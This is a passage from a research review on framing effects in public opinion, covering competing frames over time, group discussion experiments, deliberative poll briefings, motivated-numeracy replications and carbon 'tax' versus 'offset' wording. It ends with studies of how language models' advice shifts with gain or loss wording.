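Most framing experiments measure opinion once, which Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) criticise because real campaigns unfold over time. A voter may hear one side in September and the other in October. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman 2010) reports two experiments in which participants received opposing messages either at the same time or days or weeks apart.

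Competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together, as in earlier studies. When the messages were separated in time, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the first had faded. Two people who heard the same arguments in opposite orders could therefore end up with different opinions.

People who processed the messages more deliberately were an exception. In the experiment on the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, the researchers asked some participants to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They asked others to rate how dynamic the language was, which gave them less reason to form an opinion as they read. The first group had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

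A simple model shows how both patterns can occur. Suppose each frame moves opinion by 10 points when a person hears it alone. Let *r* be the fraction of the first frame's effect that remains when the second arrives, and *k* the fraction of the second frame's usual effect that the person accepts. Then

final shift towards the first frame = 10*r* − 10*k*

| Situation | *r* | *k* | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
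| Both frames at once | 1 | 1 | None |
| Weeks apart, and the first has faded | 0.3 | 1 | 7 points towards the second |
| Weeks apart, and the person defends an earlier opinion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 points towards the first |

These invented numbers show why a stable opinion can still be influenced by framing. In the last row, the person's opinion depends on which side spoke first, and in the row above, on which side spoke last. Deliberate processing would remove the influence of order only if it made *r* and *k* equal, so that the person gave an argument the same weight whenever they heard it.

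Rating each argument as it arrives is only one kind of deliberation, and it encourages people to commit early. The result fits the path-dependence model's prediction for people who defend their earlier conclusions. Participants who had to compare both messages before judging them might have behaved quite differently.

Druckman and colleagues studied opinions on health care policy over several sessions and let some participants choose what to read between sessions. These participants held on to the opinions they had formed in response to the first frame and rejected later frames. The researchers attributed this to people seeking information that agreed with what they had already read. Repeating the first frame several times had a similar effect. Advice to "read more about the issue" could therefore strengthen a framing effect if the first frame also guides the reading.

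### The average effect of competition

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 political framing experiments, found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed.

By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. For a policy that divides the public evenly, a medium effect is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% support, and a small one is closer to the difference between 46% and 54%. Effects in individual experiments vary a lot.

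Amsalem and Zoizner infer that citizens are more competent than some scholars think. The small effects under competition show that politicians have less power over opinion when someone answers them, but these effects are weaker evidence of competence. Two equally persuasive frames would produce a small average effect even among people who accepted every message uncritically. The average can also include both equally persuasive pairs, which cancel out, and unequal pairs that still move opinion a good deal.

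Another weakness of the comparison is that experiments with competing frames may also have used different issues or weaker messages than those without. Chong and Druckman randomly assigned people in the same study to different combinations of frames, so their experiments are better evidence about the effect of competition itself.

The negligible effect on behaviour is also ambiguous. People may reconsider before they act and find the frame no longer persuades them. But voting, donating or volunteering also takes time or money, so many people who have changed their minds will not act.

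### Serious problems and unchanged policy views

A question can bring competing considerations to mind even without an opposing speaker. Sahn and colleagues studied such questions in January 2020, using equivalent wordings in a survey of 3,510 American adults about high school graduation, drinking water, access to hospitals and plastic debris in fish. About half evaluated one of these problems, and the rest evaluated a policy to reduce one.

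The problem descriptions gave either the good share or the bad share of the same total. For example, people read that 80% of fresh-caught fish at market were free of contamination by debris, or that 20% were contaminated. They then answered four questions on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average rating of the problem | Positive wording | Negative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.06 | 3.73 | 0.67 |
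| Worry | 3.45 | 3.92 | 0.47 |
| Seriousness | 4.26 | 4.74 | 0.48 |
| Priority for government | 4.29 | 4.57 | 0.28 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The effect on a combined score was 0.75 points for marine debris and between 0.30 and 0.44 for the other issues. Earlier evidence on seriousness is less consistent. Sahn and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues on drunk driving and wildlife conservation, in which the wording did not affect how serious people thought the problems were.

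In the policy half of the survey, participants read the same kind of problem description, followed by a proposal that would either raise the good share from 80% to 90% or cut the bad share from 20% to 10%. Here, by contrast, the wording made no significant difference to whether they approved of the policy, would support a petition for it or would volunteer to help. This held for all four issues.

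The null result is fairly informative. The difference in the combined problem score had a standard error of 0.074, and the policy half of the survey had nearly as many people. If their answers varied by a similar amount, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 points, which is less than half the effect on the problem score, but it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

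Sahn and colleagues suggest that a question about government action may have prompted more deliberation or drawn on people's existing beliefs. They found slight support for the second explanation, since party loyalty was more closely related to views on government priority than to anger, worry or seriousness. People also read in the policy text that the programme would cost $10 billion a year and involve tax incentives and new regulations. Someone who dislikes federal spending could oppose it under either wording without thinking much about the percentages.

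People may also have stopped paying attention before the end of a long description, where the policy's expected results appeared. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the framed description of the problem came first. No one rated both a problem and a policy, so the design can't show that anyone became more worried and then, on reflection, decided that worry was a poor reason to support the proposal.

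Question order may also have mattered. When respondents answered the anger question first, negative wording raised perceived seriousness by 0.75 points, compared with 0.37 when they answered it later. Sahn and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the difference was barely significant. If the difference holds up, asking people how angry a problem makes them strengthens their response to how it is described.

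Wording can affect policy choices when people have little else to base them on. In a 1988 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, people chose between two economic policies described only by their inflation rates and their effects on employment. When the descriptions gave employment rates of 90% and 95%, 46% of people chose the policy with more jobs. When they gave unemployment rates of 10% and 5%, 64% did. Participants chose between two hypothetical policies instead of rating one realistic proposal, so the studies are not directly comparable. But the contrast fits the idea that cost, party loyalty and views about government can outweigh a frame, whether or not people think carefully about them.

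## Experiments on group discussion

Whether a conversation supplies what a framed message leaves out may depend largely on what the people talking have already read.

### Conversations about campaign finance

Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested whether group discussion reduces framing effects, using articles about campaign finance reform. One article presented the reform as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to curb special interests. Some participants gave their opinions without discussing the issue. Others first discussed it in small groups, in which either everyone had read the same article or some had read one and some the other.

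Without discussion, people who had read about special interests supported the reform more than people who had read about free speech. Talking to others who had read the same article did not reduce this difference, but talking in mixed groups eliminated it. The framing effect had faded in any case when the researchers questioned people again about ten days later. Mixed discussion therefore matters most for people who have to decide soon after reading.

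Druckman and Nelson concluded that deliberation improves the quality of opinions, a view that Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, classes as optimistic. Simple conformity could produce the same results. Suppose each person ignores the arguments and moves a share *m* of the way towards the average opinion in the group. In a mixed group,

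difference after discussion = (1 − *m*) × difference before

Discussion between people who read different articles could reduce a framing effect just because people move towards their group's average opinion. If support averages 60 out of 100 among readers of one article and 40 among readers of the other, people in an evenly mixed group would move towards 50, and the difference would disappear if they moved all the way. In groups that read the same article, the averages would stay at 60 and 40. To rule out this explanation, researchers could check whether mixed discussion brings opinions closer to people's own values, as hearing both sides did in Sniderman and Theriault's surveys.

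### Opposite descriptions of the same problem

Druckman's 2004 experiment used equivalence framing problems, including the disease problem. Some participants read one wording and answered alone. Others also read the opposite wording, as a counterframe. The rest discussed the problem, either in groups where everyone had read the same wording or in groups that included readers of both.

The framing effect was strongest among people who read one wording and answered alone. Counterframes and discussion in mixed groups both weakened the effect and often eliminated it. Discussion in groups whose members had all read the same wording reduced it less reliably. Counterframes worked without any conversation, so mixed groups probably help largely because their members hear the other description. A leaflet that gave both descriptions might be as effective.

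Druckman also found that expertise made people less susceptible to framing, whereas the accountants in the later study showed the full effect. The accountants answered alone, and expertise may be more useful in a group, where one person who sees that 200 saved means 400 dead can tell the rest.

### Groups that make one choice

Committees and families often have to agree on a single decision. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether such groups are more or less susceptible to framing than individuals.

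In 1986 Neale and colleagues had people answer the disease problem and other scenarios alone, then again as a group with the same wording. The groups showed a smaller framing effect. The researchers suggested that discussion draws attention to the relevant issues and away from the wording.

Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993), in *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, had people answer a problem alone and then in a group, with either the same wording or the opposite one. According to Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, the same wording increased the framing effect on the disease problem, at least for gains, and the opposite wording reduced it. Discussion may not have caused the reduction, because people who have seen both wordings can carry over their first answer, as LeBoeuf and Shafir's students did.

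In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) compared groups whose members had all seen the same frame with groups whose members had seen different ones. Participants first stated a preference between a risky option and a risk-free one, then considered the same problem or a related one as a group. The framing effect grew in the same-frame groups and fell to zero in the mixed groups.

| Study | Groups that shared a frame, compared with no discussion | Groups exposed to both frames |
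|---|---|---|
| Neale and colleagues | Smaller effect | Not tested |
| Paese and colleagues | Larger effect, at least for gains | Smaller effect |
| Yaniv | Larger effect | No effect |
| Druckman and Nelson | No change | No effect |

The zero framing effect in mixed groups is weaker evidence for the benefits of discussion than it seems. If a mixed group agrees on one option, its gain readers and loss readers have made the same choice, so the gap between them is zero by definition, even if the group chose by tossing a coin. A better test would ask members to answer a new framed problem on their own afterwards, to see whether they had learned to restate such problems.

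#### What a vote does to the gap

A group can also show a larger framing effect than its members without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three people vote, and each independently prefers the sure option with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of them choose it is

P(majority) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With the average figures for the disease problem, *p* is 0.63 under the gain wording and 0.41 under the loss wording. The formula then gives a majority for the sure option in about 69% of groups under the gain wording and 37% under the loss wording, so the gap grows from 22 percentage points to 32.

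Pooling opinions can correct individual mistakes, but *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) notes that this depends on people having independent access to some true information. It also lists amplifying individual biases among the ways that groups fail. A shared wording pushes every member's answer in the same direction, so adding voters increases the wording's influence on the outcome.

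If groups of three show the same framing gap as individuals, discussion may still have helped by offsetting some of the increase that voting alone would have caused.

#### The West Nile virus experiments

Milch and colleagues tested 34 groups of three people who already knew each other, mostly from student clubs and workplaces. The groups answered a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatened 600 students, and the outcomes were worded as students protected or students infected. In half the groups, the members had already answered the problem alone, while the other half first saw it together.

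The individuals showed a significant framing effect and the groups did not, but the difference between them was not significant. Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012), in *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, added 33 groups of strangers who talked by conference call. After excluding three groups, they found a significant effect in the combined sample. The published counts give these results, with the formula's prediction for comparison:

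| | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 individuals, before discussion | 52% | 19% | 33 points |
| 64 groups | 44% | 17% | 27 points |
| Prediction if three individuals simply voted | 53% | 10% | 43 points |

The gap was about 5 points smaller in groups than among individuals, but the standard error was roughly 14 points, so discussion could have halved the gap or enlarged it considerably. The groups' gap was 16 points smaller than the voting prediction, but with samples this small, that difference could be due to chance.

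Milch and colleagues had expected groups to do better. They reasoned that one member could notice that protecting 200 people leaves 400 infected, and easily convince the others. The rough model used earlier for written reasons, with a gap of 30 points among people who miss the other description and 15 among those who think of it, suggests how much this might help. If each person has a 20% chance of thinking of it and always mentions it, the chance that a group of three hears it is

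1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 0.49

The expected gap then falls from 27 points to about 23, before any effect of voting. An experiment with 64 groups is unlikely to detect such a small benefit.

The reasons people wrote after choosing suggest that the missing description often stayed missing:

| Average number of mentions | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or saving, individuals | 1.13 | 0.57 |
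| Helping or saving, groups | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Illness or death, individuals | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Illness or death, groups | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Groups wrote about saving people almost as often under the loss wording as under the gain wording. But groups that read the gain wording hardly ever wrote about the people who would fall ill. The groups' notes cover only part of what they discussed, so some groups may have mentioned illness aloud.

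Whether a group mentioned certainty predicted its choice better than the wording did. Of the 22 groups that did not mention certainty in their written reasons, 20 gambled, compared with 3 of the 12 that did. The recorded discussions showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that groups thought of certainty only afterwards, to justify having chosen the sure option.

#### Whether people should prepare alone

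Answering alone beforehand did not significantly affect the groups' choices about the virus. It did affect their answers in a second task, about whether to take prize money now or wait three months for more. In one version, groups stated how much extra they would want for waiting instead of taking $65 now. In the other, they stated the least they would accept now instead of $75 in three months. The two offers are not strictly equivalent, so this is a looser kind of framing.

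Groups that first saw the task together were very patient when asked about waiting. Their average answers imply that $65 now was worth about the same to them as $66 in three months, compared with about $75 under the other wording. Among groups whose members had prepared alone, the sums were about $72 when asked about waiting and $69 under the other wording, a difference that was not significant.

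Preparing alone may therefore give people opinions that a discussion is less likely to change, for better or worse. This is also relevant to using AI to prepare people for a discussion. The money result is fragile, though, because it comes from only 15 unprepared groups, split between two wordings. The patient groups also talked for about seven minutes on average, compared with two and a half for unprepared groups with the other wording. The longer discussion may have made them patient, or they may have talked longer because they were considering more reasons.

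### How discussion amplifies a shared frame

Voting can enlarge a framing effect without persuasion, but discussion can also make each member more convinced. Suppose three people read the gain wording of the disease problem, and each thinks of two reasons for the sure programme and one for the gamble:

| | For the sure programme | For the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 people will certainly live; the gamble may save nobody | The gamble may save everyone |
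| Ben | The gamble may save nobody; it will probably fail | The gamble may save everyone |
| Chloe | 200 people will certainly live; officials shouldn't bet with lives | The gamble may save everyone |
| All three together | Four different reasons | One reason |

Each person starts with two reasons for the sure programme and one for the gamble, and leaves having heard four for the programme and one for the gamble. The wording led them to think of different reasons for the programme but only the most obvious one for the gamble, so discussion added reasons only for the programme. This happens without anyone saying anything false or pressuring the others. Three people who read the loss wording could become just as confident in the gamble.

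Suppose Chloe read the loss wording instead. She points out that 400 people will certainly die under the sure programme and that the gamble may save everyone, though it may also save nobody. The group now has three different reasons for the sure programme and two for the gamble. The reasons are more evenly balanced than when Ana and Ben started, and both have heard about the deaths.

This example relies on persuasive-arguments theory, which explains shifts in group opinion by the number and strength of the arguments people hear. Milch and colleagues cite evidence for it from research on why groups sometimes take more risk than their members would alone. According to the theory, discussion amplifies the framing effect only if members contribute different reasons. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had all thought of the same two reasons for the sure programme, the balance would have stayed at two to one.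 This might help explain why same-frame discussion amplified the effect in Yaniv's experiment but not in Druckman and Nelson's. In their same-frame groups, everyone had read the same article and may have had little to add.

Members of a mixed group also have to share information that only some of them have. *Group decision making* describes a study in which groups discussed candidates for president of a student government. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. They rarely did when each member had only part of the information and that part made a worse candidate look better. Similarly, if only one person has read a different description, they may not mention it, particularly if everyone else already agrees.

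### Forums and their briefing materials

Deliberative polls are meant to give people better conditions for discussion than they usually have. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, then give participants a balanced briefing, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. Barisione argues that organisers can still impose a frame through the briefing, the questions and the choice of experts, without intending to and without any participant noticing.

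A list of arguments for and against does not solve this problem. In a briefing that presents pensions as a question of cost, a supporter of a higher retirement age might write that it would keep the system affordable, and an opponent might reply that more immigration would do so too. The reply is a counterargument, but both sides are still discussing how to pay for pensions. A counterframe would shift the discussion to a different question, such as what society owes people who have done heavy physical work for forty years. The two sides of a briefing can be equally long and equally well argued without anyone raising that question.

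Barisione's main example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 citizens from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Participants' opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% before the event to 42% afterwards, the largest change on any of the dozens of opinion questions. The share of correct answers to nine factual questions rose from 39% to 55%.

Barisione's reading of the briefing found that it consistently presented pensions in economic terms:

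- It opened with the cost of supporting an ageing population.
- The only two facts it listed were about the shrinking workforce and the ageing population.
- One of its closing questions warned of unbearably high contributions and taxes.
- Of its 18 arguments about possible reforms, only the last four dealt with fairness, hardship at work or risks to individuals.

The choice of organisers may have reinforced this frame. A think tank committed to European integration drafted the material, and members of only four of the European Parliament's eight political groups reviewed it. The European institutions hosted the event, and EU policy already favoured keeping older people in work.

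This is reasonable evidence that the briefing favoured one way of thinking about pensions, but it depends on one researcher's judgement. The briefing also raised poverty among the elderly in its closing questions, and another reader might have given that more weight. The economic frame was also not necessarily misleading, since an ageing population makes pensions harder to fund, and people who learn this have a good reason to change their minds.

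Barisione acknowledges that the poll can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of better arguments. A change of 24 points among 367 people is far too large to be sampling error, but everyone received the same briefing. No second group read a briefing that presented pensions as a matter of fairness, so nobody can calculate a framing effect.

Observational studies of forums can still use surveys to measure how opinions and knowledge changed, and the briefing to identify which considerations the organisers stressed. Recordings could show whether participants questioned the organisers' definition of the problem or raised an issue the briefing had left out. Participants in a citizens' conference in France on genetically modified crops may have done neither. Barisione cites research that found their discussions tended to focus on national competition, as the organisers' framing had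 suggested. But the researchers could not observe what the same citizens would have discussed with different materials.

An experiment could randomly assign small groups to read one of two briefings that contain the same facts, one emphasizing costs and the other fairness. It would also need people who read each briefing without discussing it. Discussion would reduce the framing effect if opinions differed less between the two briefings among people who talked than among those who only read. The researchers would need many groups, because the opinions of people who talk together are not independent. Mixing readers of both briefings in some groups would show whether the make-up of the group matters as much in a long forum as it did in Druckman and Nelson's short conversations.

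Barisione proposes that organisers first ask people with different views how they would define the problem, then involve them in writing the briefing. Independent "reframers" would encourage participants to consider the issue in other terms, especially early on, making it more likely that someone offers a counterframe. But the organisers would still have to choose the reframers, who would in turn have to choose which alternatives to suggest.

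## Studies of reflection and political identity

A counterframe helps only if people are willing to consider it, and on political issues they may not be. Some researchers argue that reflective people are especially good at defending what their own side believes. If so, reflection would make people more responsive to frames that suit their political identity. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from tasks that don't involve framing, and later studies have cast doubt on much of it.

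### Why reflective people might be more partisan

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge information by how well it serves some goal other than accuracy. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, suggests that this goal is often to stay in good standing with a group. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over an unpopular opinion. Anyone can fit in by copying the group, but reflective people can also find flaws in opposing evidence and notice when a technical finding threatens their side, so Kahan expected them to be more partisan.

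In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan points out that people with the highest scores on reasoning tests are the most divided over climate change and gun control. This doesn't show that reasoning causes the division, because these people may also follow politics more closely and know their party's positions better. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook, however, found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, and people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs.

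In Kahan's 2013 experiment, 1,750 American adults took the cognitive reflection test and then said whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Just before giving that opinion, some read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that people who reject it score higher. Both liberals and conservatives rated the test more favorably when they had read that their own side scored higher.

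Reflective people were more divided in only one of these conditions. Among participants who read that climate sceptics score higher, the gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans was 28 points larger for people with two correct answers than for people with none (95% confidence interval 9 to 47). Among those who read that sceptics score lower, the difference was only 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kahan suggests that less reflective people may miss what such a finding implies about their side. But less reflective participants were sharply divided when they read that sceptics score lower, so they evidently understood the implication in that condition.

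### The gun-ban table

The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of invented results. For some people the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers for one version:

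| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase (not shown to participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Two shortcuts wrongly make the ban look harmful. The first compares outcomes only among cities with a ban, where crime rose in far more cities than it fell (223 against 75). The second compares the number of cities where crime rose, which was higher with a ban than without one (223 against 107). The correct method is to compare the percentage of cities in each group where crime rose, which was lower with a ban. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer, so the researchers could use the same numbers to support or contradict either party's position.

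The task was hard, and 59% of participants got it wrong. On the skin-cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. On the gun-ban version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's side. The researchers' model estimated how much more often people with seven correct answers on the numeracy test read the table correctly than people with three:

| Correct reading of the table | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
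|---|---|---|
| The ban reduced crime | 32 points | 3 points |
| The ban increased crime | 11 points | 21 points |

As a result, the parties were further apart among highly numerate people. These people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy and suggest that highly numerate people accept a quick reading they like but check one they dislike. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be very small.

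Highly numerate people did at least as well as others on every version, so even at face value the result doesn't mean that skill made people worse at reading unwelcome evidence. The highly numerate were more polarised because their skill helped them much more when the correct answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome.

### Replications

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, published the same year, Ballarini and Sloman reported that people favoured their own side when reading the table but that numeracy did not increase this bias. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that small convenience samples might miss the effect because they don't represent ordinary Americans.

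Later replication attempts also gave little support to the original result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. They class Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, but Glüer and Spectre, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, list it among the studies that did not find the effect.

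Stagnaro and colleagues then addressed the complaint about samples by using a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. Each person read a table with the original numbers about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

People were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so partisan bias was real. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount for welcome and unwelcome answers. The results for gun control differed most from the original:

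| Advantage when the correct answer suited a person's politics | Less numerate people | More numerate people |
|---|---|---|
| Original gun-ban experiment | 25 points | 45 points |
| Gun control in the 2023 replication | 19 points | 2 points |

The two studies divided people by numeracy in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The apparent drop from 19 points to 2 was also not statistically significant, with fewer than 500 people on that topic. Across all five topics, numeracy neither increased nor reduced partisan bias. This result is the strongest evidence against motivated numeracy, because the sample was twice as large as the original study's and more representative.

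Some other null results are less informative. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. If people show no partisan bias, a study can't reveal much about whether numeracy amplifies it.

### Prior beliefs instead of loyalty

Even if the motivated-numeracy effect were reliable, group loyalty need not be its cause. Stagnaro and colleagues note that people who reason well may rely more on what they already believe about the topic. Democrats and Republicans have different beliefs about gun control, so either cause could produce the same results.

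For example, suppose people think that a quick reading of such a table is right 70% of the time, and that the study's true result reflects what bans really do. The quick reading is that the ban increased crime. Someone who was 80% sure that bans reduce crime started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of that belief. After the quick reading, the odds are

4 × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1

or about 63%. This person still thinks the quick reading is probably wrong and has a good reason to check it. For someone who thought there was only a 20% chance that bans reduce crime, the odds are

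0.25 × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.11 to 1

or about 10%, so checking seems pointless. Among people who do check, the numerate are more likely to find the right answer. Numeracy therefore helps more when the right answer is the expected one, without anyone trying to protect an identity.

The evidence for the prior-beliefs explanation is also mixed. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 online workers and found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their earlier opinion on whether gun control reduces crime, but not when they sorted them by political identity. This favours the explanation, but they registered their analysis plan only after analysing data from 429 participants. Stagnaro and colleagues found that prior beliefs did not change the benefit of numeracy. After they accounted for those beliefs, participants were still 8 points more accurate when the result suited their politics, so prior beliefs don't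 explain all of the partisan bias.

A study could better separate loyalty from expectation by using a topic on which people have strong beliefs but no political side, such as whether a familiar home remedy works. If numerate people also checked tables with surprising results more carefully on such a topic, group loyalty would not be needed to explain the pattern.

### Judging the news

In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in the United Kingdom to rate news messages on political and non-political topics. People tended to favour messages that suited their ideology. Cognitive reflection was probably only weakly linked to this bias, and on political topics it was more likely to be linked to less bias than to more.

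The main recent evidence on the other side comes from a preprint, *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation*, which combines data from earlier studies with two new experiments, in the United States and Greece. More reflective people showed more political bias when judging "hard" news about policy, but not when judging "soft" news, such as sensational or human-interest stories. A frame about a tax or a welfare programme resembles hard news, so reflection might make partisans more receptive to frames that favour their side, even if it doesn't generally make them more biased.

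However, people also use what they already know to judge whether a story is true. Reflective people may know more about policy and find stories that contradict their beliefs less plausible. The difference between hard and soft news could therefore be due to either loyalty or prior belief.

### How these tasks differ from framing

In the gun-ban experiment, swapping the column headings changed what the data showed, not just the wording, so people should have changed their answers. Those who didn't made a mistake. Kahan's 2013 experiment also gave people different information, because the claim that sceptics score higher contradicts the claim that they score lower.

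Yu and Opfer found something closer to a framing effect. They presented the same numbers either in the usual table or as shaded number lines, which made the proportions visible. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines. Overall accuracy was about 50%, which implies that roughly 36% of answers were correct with the table and 64% with the lines. The lines helped whether the data supported or contradicted a person's politics. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) also report, in the conference poster *Motivated Numeracy*, that ideological bias fell when people saw a simpler version of the problem. A clearer description may reduce partisan errors more reliably than greater skill does.

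### A carbon "tax" or a carbon "offset"

In 2010 three researchers at Columbia University reported a series of experiments that tested the framing effect of politically loaded words. In these experiments, 898 Americans chose between identical products at two prices. The higher price included a fee to fund the reduction of carbon dioxide, and the researchers called this fee either a carbon tax or a carbon offset. For example, a return flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345 without the fee and $352 with it.

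| Share choosing the costlier product | "Offset" | "Tax" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Democrats | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| First experiment, independents | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| First experiment, Republicans | 53% | 13% | 40 points |
| Second experiment, Democrats | 64% | 62% | 2 points |
| Second experiment, independents | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Second experiment, Republicans | 58% | 26% | 32 points |

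The second experiment is the cleaner test because only the word changed, whereas the two groups in the first also read different justifications for the fee. The words may still have suggested different things, since people usually have to pay a tax but can decline to buy an offset. Someone who opposes compulsory fees has a reason to care about that difference, even though the description left open whether the fee would be mandatory.

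The researchers expected the word used for the fee to affect which reasons people thought of first, as query theory predicts. Participants in the second experiment typed their thoughts before choosing. When the fee was called a "tax", Republicans tended to list reasons for the cheaper ticket earlier than Democrats did, but the parties did not differ significantly when it was called an "offset". The order and balance of thoughts accounted for part of the party difference under the "tax" wording. The wording did not measurably affect people's mood.

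In a third experiment, the researchers told people which ticket to argue for first. When people followed what the researchers considered their natural order, support for the "tax" ticket was again highest among Democrats, lower among independents and lowest among Republicans. When they followed the opposite order, support did not differ significantly by party.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the main analysis left out people who ignored the instructions. Only 46% of Republicans agreed to start with reasons for the "tax" ticket, and those who did may have disliked the tax less to begin with. When the researchers included everyone, the difference between the parties under the natural order also did not reach conventional significance.

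None of the three experiments measured how reflective people were. They show that a person's politics can determine whether a word affects them, but not whether reflection strengthens that effect. The Democrats may have resisted the frame only because they did not mind the word "tax", and a word they disliked might have affected them as strongly.

### Frames endorsed by a party

A frame can also acquire political meaning from the person or party using it. In 2010 Slothuus and de Vreese reported survey experiments in Denmark in which people responded more favourably to a frame when their own party sponsored it. This bias was stronger on an issue that divided the parties and among more politically aware people. The result for political awareness resembles Kahan's claim, but being politically aware is not the same as being reflective. Aware people may follow their party's frames more closely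 because they know what the party stands for, or because they trust it for reasons they have already considered.

Two experiments at the University of Nevada, Reno, measured a trait closer to reflectiveness, the need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. In the first, 368 people with strong liberal or conservative identities read messages from political leaders about legal immigration. They saw their side's ideology as more supportive of immigration when one of its leaders presented that support as consistent with its ideals. Among conservatives, only those with a low need for closure responded this way.

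That could mean that more open-minded conservatives were more receptive to a frame from their own side. But the results did not replicate in a second experiment, with 469 people, about gun control. The researchers also measured what people thought their side stood for, which can change without their own opinions changing.

### Does reflection strengthen congenial frames?

The tax experiments provide good evidence that identity affects which frames people respond to, but there is very little direct evidence that reflection strengthens this effect. The case for it depends mainly on the gun-ban task, and the largest and most representative replication of that task found no such pattern. Fitz and colleagues did find larger framing effects among numerate people in a political problem, but their wordings contrasted jobs preserved with jobs lost, not one party's language with another's.

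Reflection could increase or reduce party differences in framing effects. A Republican who thinks longer about a $7 carbon tax might come up with more objections to taxes, or might notice that the money would do the same thing if the charge had another name. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to vary the wording, measure party and reflectiveness, and check whether the party difference in the framing effect is larger or smaller among more reflective people.

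That would take a large sample. Two wordings, two parties and two levels of reflectiveness make eight groups. If the groups are equal in size, the standard error of the comparison is

8σ/√*N*

Suppose the word "tax" lowers support by 20 points more among Republicans than among Democrats when people are unreflective, and by 40 points more when they are reflective. If the standard deviation of support is about 50 points, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in the gap between the parties. The largest of the three tax experiments analysed 337 people.

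## Experiments on the frames AI systems introduce

A politician usually picks a frame on purpose. An AI system can pass one on without anyone having picked it, and can do so in what looks like neutral help. Researchers have studied three ways this happens:

| Route | Example | Who or what researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that follows the user's wording | A user who mentions a 40% chance of failure gets more discouraging advice than one who mentions a 60% chance of success | Models |
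| Summaries that change tone or emphasis | A glowing review becomes a lukewarm one | Models |
| Writing help that suggests one side's points | An assistant completes the sentences of an essay with arguments for standardised tests | People |

Tests on models show how often a frame reaches the user. They can't show whether it changes what the user decides.

### Advice that follows the user's wording

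In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) prepared 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Each scenario also had versions with success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. Seven language models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

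The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons:

| Advice under the gain wording | Advice under the loss wording | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The same | 67.6% |
| Uncertain | No | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 10.2% |
| No, or uncertain | Uncertain, or yes | 1.9% |
| Yes, or no | The opposite | 0.6% |

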